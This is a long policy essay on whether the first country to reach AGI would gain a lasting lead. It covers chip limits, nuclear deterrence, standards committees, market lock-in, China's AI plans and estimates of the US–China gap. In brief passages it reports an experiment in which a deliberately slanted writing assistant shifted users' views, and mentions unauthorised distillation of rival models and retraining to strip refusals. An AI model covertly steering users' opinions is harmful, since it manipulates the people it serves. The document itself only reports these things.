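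A rival can also learn from a model without obtaining its weights. In adversarial distillation, a developer gains unauthorised access to a competitor's model and trains its own model on the answers. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work on China, says this method has let Chinese developers make gains at a speed and scale they could not otherwise have achieved. A government could prevent this by using its first AGI only for research inside a secure facility, but it would then give up the customers it needs to build the largest ecosystem.

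Stolen weights are useful only to someone with the chips to run them, and this limit on theft matters more than secrecy. If B steals the weights at month 3, as before, but has a fifth of A's chips, it can run a fifth as many AI researchers. If research speed rises in proportion to their number, A continues at ten times the old pace while B manages only twice the old pace. By month 6, A is 24 months ahead again, and by month 12 it is 72 months ahead. That is a bigger gap than in the original example, where B stole nothing but could run AGI at full speed.

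The assumption of proportional speed overstates A's advantage, because ten thousand researchers rarely achieve ten times as much as one thousand. But in the example, A stays ahead because it has more chips, and the date it reached AGI hardly matters. If B had been the country with five times as many chips, it would have overtaken A soon after stealing the model. A lasting advantage therefore depends more on computing power than on reaching AGI a few months early.

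Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the idea of a durable lead in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). The paper examines the argument that countries must give up safety rules to win the race. Giving them up makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting technological lead, and Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread too fast for that. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months, and concludes that trading permanent safety for temporary speed is senseless.

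Those percentages are weaker evidence than they look. They compare scores, and a 2 per cent gap might take a week or a year to close. Scores also bunch together when several models approach the top of a scale. More importantly, the percentages come from a period when people did most of the research. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can accept every figure in Abiri's article and reply that a lead of a few months will matter only once AI takes over that research.

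Anyone who makes that reply has to accept that being ahead now is worth much less than politicians suggest, since today's leads would fade within months and only the lead at the threshold would count. A government would have to be ahead at the right moment, without knowing when that moment will come. Abiri's evidence therefore weakens the case for constant haste more than it weakens the theory of an intelligence explosion.

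### Why nuclear deterrents might survive

Even a country that keeps its lead has to deal with opponents that have nuclear weapons, and Fearon thinks the argument for domination fails on this point. He uses "AGI" to cover everything up to superintelligence, so his objection applies to more capable systems too.

Fearon's starting point is that nuclear weapons let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and 7 per cent of that of the United States, and its economy is tiny compared with either. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now its bombs make it quite secure against invasion. If America's existing advantages in wealth and weapons cannot overcome North Korea's deterrent, Fearon sees no reason why a still richer America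 should do better. This is a serious problem for the view that a country could dominate others simply by outgrowing them.

To escape the threat of retaliation, a country would need either to destroy all its opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike or to build a near-perfect defence.

A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of things would have to work on the first attempt, without a realistic test beforehand. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, and each attempt was independent, it would have only about a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all, and a single surviving launcher could still destroy a city. Fearon adds that the defender can keep making this harder with decoys.

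An attacker might use AGI to disable the weapons by hacking them or their control systems. Militaries already keep much of this equipment disconnected from outside networks, and Fearon expects them to isolate it more rigorously as the threat grows. Cutting an opponent's communications would disrupt them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications were restored.

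He sees defence as no easier. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys multiply the number of targets. Even if a missile shield were perfect, an opponent could still attack with uncrewed submarines or small bombs smuggled in with drugs. American missile defence already appears to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances on its own.

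Fearon admits that an AGI able to brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons would defeat these precautions. But he objects to arguments that assume AGI will have whatever abilities the conclusion requires. If one side could acquire godlike powers, he says, racing for them would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

Those who think the first country to build AGI would dominate can reasonably object that Fearon's countermeasures take years to build, while a rival might have only months during an intelligence explosion. Fearon answers that most of the countermeasures do not require AGI, so a country can start on them before its opponent has it. The United States, Russia and China have all spent decades making their forces hard to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and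 Mueller, 2026) proposes a similar policy, in which a country relies on resilience and countermeasures instead of on winning the race.

Another reply is that most countries have neither nuclear weapons, which only nine possess, nor a nuclear-armed ally. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a country take territory from a non-nuclear opponent, or territory that a nuclear-armed opponent does not regard as vital. He mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which AI-guided missiles might disable American forces early on. His argument therefore allows for a winner that could coerce much of the world but could not conquer its main rival. Such a winner would not meet Bostrom's definition.

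Fearon's argument also concerns what AGI could do, but governments act on what they believe it could do. A leader who wrongly thought a rival was about to neutralise their country's deterrent might attack first, so the danger of war does not depend on whether Fearon is right.

### From invention to armed force

Nuclear weapons limit what the winner can do with military superiority, and that superiority might also be slow to arrive. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compare AI with electricity, another general-purpose technology, one that improves many different activities. They argue that such technologies change military power broadly but after a long delay, and that much of the effect is indirect. Electricity helped armies through factories, communications and many smaller uses, each of which needed new equipment and people who knew how to operate it. The countries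 that benefited most were those with a strong industrial base in the technology, not necessarily those that invented it.

If AGI follows this pattern, a six-month lead is far too short to secure a lasting advantage. After an AI system designs an excellent drone swarm, people still have to build the factories, secure the components, train the crews and write the doctrine. Fearon points out that these steps involve thousands of small decisions by people who disagree and do not share everything they know. The Cipher Brief article says that the American military can take over a year just to certify a supplier and its model. By then, country B in the hypothetical race would have had AGI for at least six months.

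The race to AGI is only one of the contests that matter. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which summarises their article in Foreign Affairs, Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre list integrating AI into national security organisations and into the economy as separate races. They think the United States may hold a narrow lead in the race to AGI but is in a far more precarious position in the other races. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* similarly argues that AGI could bring about surprise only if militaries had built it into their actual capabilities.

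AGI might shorten the delay that Ding and Dafoe describe because, unlike electricity, it could write the training manuals, redesign the production line and operate the robots. It would help most with planning and least with steps that need building materials or government approval. A delay of decades might shrink to years, which would still be longer than the window in most accounts of the race. To fit within that window, the country would need plenty of robots and factories before AGI arrived. China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations, according to the Cipher Brief article, so the best-prepared country might not be the first to build AGI.

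Cyber operations are the clearest exception, because an AI system can write and launch an attack without waiting for a factory to build anything. Fearon takes seriously the possibility that one country could find and remove every intrusion in its own systems while disabling its enemy's communications and sensors, which would make its ordinary forces much more effective, at least in the short run. He does not know whether this is realistic, or whether the enemy would notice beforehand. He also expects AGI to help defenders find intrusions, so the advantage might disappear once both sides had AGI. In the invented race, country A would then have six months to use its advantage.

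## Does arriving first decide whose standards the world uses?

A country that could not dominate its rivals might still supply the technology they all use. Countries have done this before, with railways, mobile phones and the internet, but being first was rarely enough. How much being first helps depends on whether a committee or a market chooses the standard, and on how much each user gains from using the same technology as everyone else.

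### How committees choose

ISO and IEC are private associations of national standards bodies. They formed a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the committee works on foundational standards, data, trustworthiness and the uses of AI.

Any national body can propose a standard. The committee takes up the project if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and several of them promise to provide experts. The experts write drafts, and the national bodies comment on them. Near the end, each country casts one vote, and the draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. In December 2020 ISO listed 31 participating members and 16 observers on the committee, so the United States and a few close allies could not have passed anything alone.

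A standard is voluntary by itself, but it gains force when a law refers to it or a large buyer insists on it. World Trade Organization rules also require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a voluntary standard can become a condition of selling abroad.

The ITU is different because it is a United Nations agency whose members are governments. Companies can join its technical work, but governments have the final say on anything with regulatory consequences. Its recommendations are voluntary too, unless a country writes them into law.

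The United States holds the most prominent positions in SC 42. ISO lists ANSI, the American standards body, as the secretariat and Wael Diab as chairman until the end of 2027. The secretariat organises the work but has no extra vote. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists 34 resolutions, all unanimous unless marked otherwise. Such resolutions are often housekeeping, so they are poor evidence that countries agree about AI. But a committee that seeks unanimity gives a technological leader few chances to dictate standards.

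Influence inside ISO and IEC seems to come mainly from good organisation at home. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, summarises surveys of more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews. They found that a country's companies did well when they learned early what was on the international agenda and then took a common position. American institutions made this possible in accounting, where American interests tended to prevail, but not in product standards, where European interests usually won even though the United States had a far larger economy than any European country. ISO and IEC produce product standards, so this is evidence against the idea that the largest ecosystem automatically sets formal standards.

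The research behind Büthe and Mattli's *The New Global Rulers* is old and mostly concerns Americans and Europeans. A later report, *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*, finds that China has "dramatically increased" its participation and leadership in both bodies. Beijing can probably get its companies to take a common position more easily than Washington can, which should help it if Büthe and Mattli are right. But they also found that states themselves played little part in the process, so a delegation obviously taking orders from its government might do worse.

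Building AGI would not give a country an extra vote in international standards bodies, but it could let the country's engineers write the first draft of a standard, because they would know before anyone else which tests and definitions the new kind of system needs. This advantage would last until other delegations had comparable systems to study.

### How markets lock in a technology

A market standard emerges from buyers' separate choices, and under some conditions the early choices decide the later ones. The economist W. Brian Arthur described these conditions in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), and later in a well-known article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

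Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time. Half of the customers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but all of them also gain something from having fellow users, who write manuals, find faults and make compatible products. Take a customer who prefers B by an amount *d* and gains *s* from each fellow user. She will choose A anyway if the gain from its extra users is greater than her preference for B:

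*s* × (A's users − B's users) > *d*

She switches once A leads by more than *d*/*s* users. If *d* is 10, the lead must exceed 20 users when *s* is 0.5 and 100 users when *s* is 0.1. As *s* approaches zero, the required lead grows without limit, so nothing locks in.

Once A passes that point, customers who prefer B choose A as well, so A's lead can only grow. Before then, the lead goes up or down by one as each customer arrives, like a running count of heads against tails, so the same mathematics can be used to calculate how much a head start helps. In the table, both groups have preferences of strength 10, and A starts with ten users and B with none.

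| Gain per fellow user (*s*) | Lead that locks in the market | Chance that A wins | Average number of further customers before lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | more than 20 | 74% | about 340 |
| 0.1 | more than 100 | 55% | about 10,000 |
| 0 | none | no winner | never |

With the same ten-user head start, A has a 74 per cent chance of winning in one market and barely better than even odds in another. Where *s* is small, the contest also lasts much longer, so rivals have more time to improve.

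Arthur made the strong assumptions that customers choose once, do not look ahead, and pick between technologies that nobody owns. He also noted that two technologies can share a market permanently if the gains from extra users level off.

Arthur's critics Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that a better technology usually has an owner with a reason to rescue it. Puffert's *Path Dependence* explains this with one of Arthur's examples. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten users. Technology B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. Customers who arrive one by one and consider only the current value all choose A, although B would have been better for everybody after the first thirty. But B's owner could sell below cost until B had twenty customers. B would then be worth 10, as much as an A that nobody used, and the owner could stop the discount.

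A determined latecomer can therefore buy its way into the market if it acts early enough and knows that its technology will improve. Puffert replies that people often don't know this. For AI, the critics' argument is a good reason to take free models seriously, because giving a model away is the largest discount a company can offer without paying people to use it.

### Early leads that held, and early leads that didn't

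In the 1980s, two sets of rules for connecting the world's computers competed for adoption. ISO had begun work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) in 1977, and most governments and large computer companies supported it. The American military had funded the other, TCP/IP, which still runs the internet. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), the governments of almost every country actively opposed the internet because they saw it as non-standard American technology. Even the US government ordered in 1988 that computers bought by federal agencies after August 1990 should use OSI.

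OSI lost anyway, and in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, the historian Andrew Russell blames the way its committees worked. Telephone engineers and computer engineers wanted incompatible designs, so the committees included both. Delegates argued over whether to write "will" or "should". Manufacturers had to buy paper copies of the finished standards from ISO, whereas TCP/IP was free. American agencies had also paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, and in January 1983 the Pentagon's research agency required its contractors to switch to it to stay on the agency's network.

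The network engineer Noel Chiappa (2013) thought this history largely accurate but too concerned with committees. In a mailing-list reply, he called TCP/IP's head start in deployment "really a Big Deal", because people on a bigger network can communicate with more people. This effect is Arthur's *s*, and it is very large for a communication network. The early lead that mattered was in connected users, and a formal standard backed by almost every government could not overcome that lead.

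The United States gained a lot from this victory. American companies built enormous businesses on the internet, and until 2016 the Commerce Department oversaw the central directory of internet names under a contract. But China runs a heavily censored internet on the same protocols. TCP/IP moves data regardless of its content, so a government could adopt the American standard and reject American ideas about free speech.

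Europe won the next contest, over digital mobile phones. European telephone administrations began work on a common system, GSM, in 1982, and in September 1987 operators from 13 countries signed an agreement to deploy it. GSM had over a million European users by the end of 1993 (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003, *Standards in wireless telephone networks*). The United States did not complete its first auction of the main digital phone frequencies until March 1995, and it let operators choose among four standards. By 1996 GSM had 21 million subscribers in more than a hundred countries.

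Arriving early helped GSM, but Europe's lead was in agreeing on a standard. Pelkmans, in *The GSM standard*, gives governance the central role and contrasts Europe's coordination of public and private actors with the non-cooperative process in the United States. Manufacturers could invest knowing that a large market would use one system. The American company Motorola held about half of the patents, but the Nordic manufacturers Ericsson and Nokia, which had worked on the standard from the start, became the leading equipment suppliers.

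CDMA, an American alternative, survived despite GSM's lead. Gandal and colleagues point out that a customer on one network could call a customer on any other, so people gained little from choosing the same standard as their friends. These connections between the networks made *s* small.

CDMA's successor, CDMA2000, took an early lead among third-generation systems but later lost it. By January 2003 it had almost 32 million subscribers, while its European-backed rival, WCDMA, had about 160,000. Gandal and colleagues warned that Europe's commitment to WCDMA could prove a very costly mistake. But most of the world's mobile customers were still on GSM networks and weren't counted in these figures because they hadn't upgraded yet. GSM operators generally chose WCDMA as their next step, and it eventually overtook CDMA2000.

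Video recorders are another case where the first product lost. Sony launched Betamax in 1975, a year before JVC launched VHS. According to Puffert, VHS took the lead for several reasons. JVC shared its system with major competitors, while Sony had no major partner. The VHS companies quickly built more factories. VHS tapes also ran longer, and early Betamax tapes were too short for an American football game. Video shops became important only after VHS was well ahead, and they then finished off Betamax by stocking more films for the more popular machine.

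Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that VHS won because it suited customers better. Others stress the alliances, or suppliers' expectation that one system would take the whole market. On either view, Sony's head start was too small to overcome a more useful rival backed by more companies.

An early start can even do harm if it commits a country to the wrong design. Japan and Europe each settled on a high-definition television standard very early. Gandal and colleagues report general agreement that the United States did better by letting designs compete for a while before it chose. The American competition produced a fully digital system, while the Japanese and European standards relied on analogue transmission.

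A company can own many of the patents essential to a standard without being able to decide who uses its products. Companies from many countries wrote the 5G mobile network standard together, and Huawei has declared more patents essential to it than any other company. Huawei can collect royalties on those patents, but it has to license them on fair terms, and it could not stop Britain from ordering its equipment out of the country's 5G networks in 2020.

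### Which parts of AI are hard to leave

Users stay with a product because of Arthur's *s* and the cost of switching, which can be high even if nobody else uses the product. Spain, for example, has kept its wide railway tracks partly because converting them would cost an estimated $5 billion. The layers of the AI stack differ in both *s* and switching costs.

| Layer | What a customer has to change in order to leave | Gain from each fellow user |
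|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's CUDA | Low-level code, performance tuning, staff skills | Large |
| A cloud provider | Location of data, security settings, software built on the provider's own services | Small |
| A model behind a common interface | An address, a key and a model name, then prompts and tests | Very small |
| The Model Context Protocol | Every connection between AI applications and outside tools | Large |

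CUDA is the software that lets programmers use Nvidia's graphics chips for general computing. Nvidia released it in 2007, and developers have since written a huge collection of tools and libraries for it. The more people use CUDA, the more likely it is that someone has already solved a new user's problem. A team that works only in a popular framework such as PyTorch can often move to other chips with modest changes, but one that has written its own low-level code may need months to make it run equally fast elsewhere.

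The American company Nvidia's position in chips is the strongest example of an early lead in AI locking in customers. But the largest customers can afford to leave, and Google trains its models on chips it designed itself. Governments can also force customers out. When Washington restricts sales of Nvidia's chips to China, Chinese developers have to switch even if they would rather not, and each one that adopts a Chinese alternative makes it more useful to the next. Export controls can therefore weaken American lock-in in chips, where it is strongest.

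Leaving a cloud provider can be just as expensive, but for different reasons. A hospital that has stored its records with Amazon and built its software on Amazon's databases has to move the records, rewrite parts of the software and retrain its staff. But it gains almost nothing from other hospitals using Amazon too, so a new hospital is free to choose another provider. High switching costs help a provider keep its existing customers, but they do much less to help it win new ones.

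Models are the easiest layer to replace. Many developers, including DeepSeek, offer access through an interface that copies OpenAI's format, so a programmer can switch models by changing a few lines of code. The larger task is retesting everything, which a careful company will do because a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another. This might take days, whereas moving away from CUDA takes months.

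Two developments could make models harder to leave. First, a chatbot that has kept years of notes about a person's work and family is more useful to that person than a new one, which makes switching harder but does not change *s*. Second, use and improvement reinforce each other in Sytsma's model, and this feedback acts like a small *s* spread over all users. So far the feedback has not been strong enough to protect early leaders. Meta's Llama models had the largest following among open-weight models in 2024, but Alibaba's Qwen models overtook them in downloads in 2025.

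The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared way to connect AI applications to outside tools such as calendars and databases. Connecting ten applications to a hundred tools could otherwise require a thousand separate connections. With a shared protocol, it takes only 110 implementations, because each application and each tool needs to support the protocol only once. Each application or tool that adopts MCP makes it more useful to everyone else, so *s* is large and a rival protocol would be hard to establish.

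Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. In December 2025 Anthropic handed it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, which looks after open software. Anyone, including Chinese companies, can use it for free. An American company therefore set a market standard by arriving early, but gained no power to charge for it or exclude anyone. If Anthropic had held that power, MCP might not have succeeded, because OpenAI and Google would have had good reason to refuse a protocol that a competitor controlled.

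The largest-ecosystem claim is therefore strongest for chips and the software written for them, where *s* is large and the owner keeps control, and weak for models, where *s* is small. In protocols, an early lead can last for decades, but openness usually prevents the country that started it from turning the lead into power. If an AGI were much better than every other model, *d* would be large and customers would move to it quickly, but they could leave just as quickly when someone else built a comparable one. AGI might also make the other layers easier to leave, since it could do tedious work such as rewriting code for a different chip.

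### Whose models the world uses

Downloads and paid use give different pictures of who is ahead. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads over the preceding year from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and American developers for about 16 per cent. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Stanford, 2025) looked at derivatives, which are new models made by adapting existing ones. In September 2025, 63 per cent of new derivatives on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models.

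Neither downloads nor derivatives measure how many people use a model. An automated system may download the same file thousands of times, and a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. Derivatives are better evidence of commitment because making one takes work, but many have hardly any users.

American models lead in paid use. In December 2025, OpenRouter, which sells access to hundreds of models through one interface, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published a study of about 100 trillion tokens of traffic from customers around the world. Closed models, most of them American, handled the majority of it. Chinese open-weight models handled about 13 per cent of the weekly volume on average, and close to 30 per cent in some weeks.

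OpenRouter's customers are unusual because they have chosen a service that makes switching models easy. They probably try new models sooner than a bank with a long contract would. The study also leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI, Google or Alibaba, and everyone who runs a model on their own machines. It is a good guide to what developers do when switching is easy, but not to the whole market.

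Use also varies widely by country. Microsoft, which sells competing services, estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. It also found DeepSeek strong in countries such as Russia, Belarus and Cuba, where American services are restricted or unavailable. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and price matters most where a monthly subscription costs a large part of a salary.

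These figures come from 2025 and early 2026, and shares that changed so much in one year could change again in the next. On a literal reading of the largest-ecosystem claim, China led in open-weight models by late 2025 without having reached AGI first, while America led in paid services. The most likely result is two large ecosystems that share many users.

### Do values travel with a model?

Bessent and the White House hope to spread American values along with American AI. The idea has some support, since researchers have found clear political differences between models from different countries.

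*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compares Chinese and foreign models' responses to 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused to answer more often, and the answers they did give tended to be shorter and less accurate. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. The department also runs American export controls, so the center's choice of narratives deserves some suspicion, but its result agrees with Pan and Xu's.

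American and European models are not neutral either. Buyl and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), had models describe thousands of political figures and then judge how favourable each description was. Models from different regions favoured different people. The same model also gave different judgments in English and in Chinese, so the answer depends on the language of the question as well as on where the model was trained.

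A slanted answer matters more if it changes the reader's mind. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, and they were more likely to argue for that side and to agree with it in a survey afterwards. This was a single session on a subject many people have no firm opinion about. It shows that a model can influence its users, but not that years of using a Chinese model would make a Kenyan or a Brazilian more sympathetic to the Communist Party. Most people use AI for things like emails and computer code, where the Party rarely comes up.

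Users can also remove some of the values that a developer builds into a model. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines avoid any filter that the developer applies only on its website, and further training can change whatever remains in the weights. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original avoided, and published the result for anyone to download. Few users will go to that trouble, and subtle bias is harder to notice than a refusal, so a developer's defaults still matter.

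A closed model gives its developer more lasting control, because the developer can change its answers at any time and customers cannot inspect or retrain the weights. American companies are therefore better placed than Chinese ones to decide how their models behave abroad, at least for customers who don't switch to another model.

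## Is China racing to AGI, and how far behind is it?

Chinese companies make some of the best AI models in the world, but that doesn't mean the Chinese state is trying to reach AGI before the United States. American officials tend to assume that it is. In a clip played on *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a podcast from the Washington think tank Brookings, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Beijing's published plans are mostly about goals other than reaching AGI first.

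### What the plans say

China's main AI policy, AI Plus, aims to spread AI through almost every industry and part of society by 2035. The State Council launched it in August 2025 in *Opinions of the State Council*. By 2027, the council wants AI deeply integrated into six areas, including industry, consumption and public administration. It also wants uptake of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by then, rising to 90 per cent by 2030. These targets concern use, so China could meet them with models well behind the American frontier if those models were cheap and reliable enough for a hospital or a car factory.

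China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature passed in March 2026 and which runs until 2030, mentions AGI. Xinhua's English-language report *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) says that the draft encourages innovation in several kinds of AI, such as agents and robots, and that the country will "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, calls this the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

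China's 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AGI in less than half a sentence of a 140-page document, according to a contributor to the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. The newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* calls the reference notable but interprets its brief, careful wording as a sign that Beijing's real concern is nearer-term applications. It also notes that many of the plan's passages on AI repeat the AI Plus document almost word for word.

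The plan is still ambitious about technology. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), it promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. But a country can spend heavily on AI without trying to build AGI. GMF's *China's Next Technology Push* reads the plan as prioritizing broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier.

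Chinese leaders talk about AI in much the same way. When Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he listed China's strengths as its data, complete industrial system, many possible applications and huge market, according to the official account translated in AEI's *China's AI Strategy*. These are the strengths of a country that expects to benefit from using AI. The government's work report of March 2026 called for large-scale commercial use in key sectors. In August 2026 the trade paper China Electronics News (2026) argued that global competition had moved from technical performance to industrial ecosystems. This resembles the White House's largest-ecosystem claim, but with China as the intended winner.

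### "General" or "general-purpose"?

The Chinese term in the Five-Year Plan is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence". *Tongyong* can mean "general", but it is also the ordinary word for "general-purpose", as in a part that fits many machines. The term could therefore refer to a machine that matches people at most mental work, or simply to a model that can both translate a letter and write code, as existing models can.

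This ambiguity has led to disagreement over China's 2017 AI plan. Some people have cited the plan as proof that China set out to build AGI, and others have replied that "general-purpose AI" is the better translation there. In 2023 the Beijing city government published measures to promote *tongyong* AI. The measures dealt with computing, data, models and applications, much like any other AI policy.

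Context sometimes shows whether *tongyong* AI means AGI or general-purpose AI. When a company founder says that *tongyong* AI is still years away, he must mean AGI. In the Five-Year Plan, the verb "explore" suggests something that does not exist yet, so AGI is probably the better reading, but "development paths" could also mean ways of developing the general-purpose models already on sale. Even if the plan does mean AGI, exploring is a modest goal compared with that of the American commission that wanted a Manhattan Project, which wrote of "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

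### A priority that is rising

Stokes's report for CNAS, *Superpowers and AGI*, considers four ways of interpreting China's approach to AGI and finds that none is enough alone. It describes the approach as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for the Chinese AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and may never be.

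Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), an Italian account of the full report, adds that AGI is not currently a formally defined national goal in China, although some Chinese companies and institutions name it as a long-term aim. Stokes also points to investment in embodied AI, which acts in the physical world through robots and other machines. Some researchers think such systems could learn a "world model", an internal representation of how objects move and what actions cause, and that this could be another route to AGI. If they are right, some of what looks like ordinary industrial policy could be AGI research.

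Other analysts think Beijing is already racing. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* calls AGI a top-priority project within an increasingly centralised planning system. It points to the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with backing from the city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says China and the United States are in a race to build AGI, and that the Chinese government shares this goal with DeepSeek and other companies and institutes.

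CSET warns against looking only for the approaches to AGI that Americans are pursuing. According to CSET's *China's Embodied AI*, many senior Chinese scientists doubt that large language models are the best way to general intelligence. An observer who tracked only chips and giant training runs might miss a Chinese breakthrough in algorithms or robotics.

These are good reasons to take Chinese research on AGI seriously, but they are weaker evidence that China is racing. Governments fund many long-term research institutes without expecting to beat a rival. A race would require haste and concentrated resources, and there is little public evidence of either. No one has identified a Chinese programme that pools the country's best chips for a single attempt at AGI.

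China could be running a secret AGI programme. Stokes points out that AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, because most of what it requires, such as chips, data centres and skilled engineers, also has civilian uses. But a very large secret programme would have to take chips from companies that already complain of having too few.

### What the companies want

The best evidence that China is racing to AGI comes from its companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective in February 2025, and seven months later he named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, also says it is working towards AGI.

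Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher who testified to the House select committee on China in April 2026, acknowledged the ambitions of DeepSeek and Alibaba but said that Chinese policymakers, and the industry as a whole, care more about making models more efficient, achieving wider adoption and building AI that works in the physical world. At Davos, speakers on a panel that included the president of Moonshot AI broadly agreed that China treats AI as a productivity upgrade for the whole economy, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. Chinese executives speaking to foreign investors have reasons to sound unthreatening, but their account matches the policies Beijing has published at home.

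The companies also have to earn money. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* describes competitors with different business models. Zhipu gets more than 60 per cent of its revenue from installing AI for businesses, while MiniMax gets about 70 per cent from customers abroad who pay to use its models. Alibaba gives models away partly to sell cloud computing. This commercial work competes with AGI research for engineers and chips, though it doesn't prevent the companies from pursuing AGI.

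Chan also notes that China is "aggressively pursuing" self-sufficiency in semiconductors. China needs its own chips for AI adoption as well as for AGI, and American export controls would give it a reason to make them even if it had no interest in AGI. Its pursuit of self-sufficiency is therefore not clear evidence of an AGI race, though people often cite it as a sign of one.

Most arguments about whether China is racing rely on a standard the United States would also fail, since it has no national AGI programme either. Congress did not act on the Manhattan Project proposal, and the American developers closest to AGI are private companies that compete with one another. If OpenAI's pursuit of AGI is enough to say the United States is racing, the same is true of China and DeepSeek. The American effort still looks more like a race, because its companies have more money and computing power and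 its government has gone further in adopting the goal as its own. The Wire China says more bluntly that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI".

That could change quickly, because a Chinese company that already wants AGI needs only more resources. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, and worry that American policy might provoke it into starting.

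### How many months behind?

American officials' descriptions of the gap are hard to reconcile. Bessent put the American lead at three to six months in April 2026, but in another clip on the June podcast he says China is "trailing substantially". Both could be true if a few months make a big difference. Independent measurements vary almost as much.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reports that the best American model was 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The figure comes from a website where people ask two unnamed chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, and the leading models score around 1,500.

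On that scale 2.7 per cent is about 40 points. The standard formula for such ratings gives the chance that the higher-rated model wins a vote as

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where *D* is the difference in points. A 40-point lead therefore means that people prefer the American answer about 56 per cent of the time. The percentage gap itself means very little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If the website added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would shrink to about 1.6 per cent, although the models and the votes would be exactly the same.

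Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models took to reach each level after an American model did. In January 2026 it reported that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. In September 2025 it found that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every test, by the widest margins in software engineering and cyber tasks. In the spring of 2026 it put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

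Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives a much smaller gap. It says the American lead in frontier models has narrowed from 12–14 months to roughly two or three. The Cipher Brief gives the same current figure in such similar language that the two should probably count as one estimate.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | March 2026 | People's votes on chatbot answers | 2.7% |
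| Epoch AI | January 2026 | Combined test scores since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | Spring 2026 | One DeepSeek model on government-run tests | About 8 months |
| AISI | 2026 | Performance on cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Asia Society | 2026 | Frontier models in general | 2–3 months |

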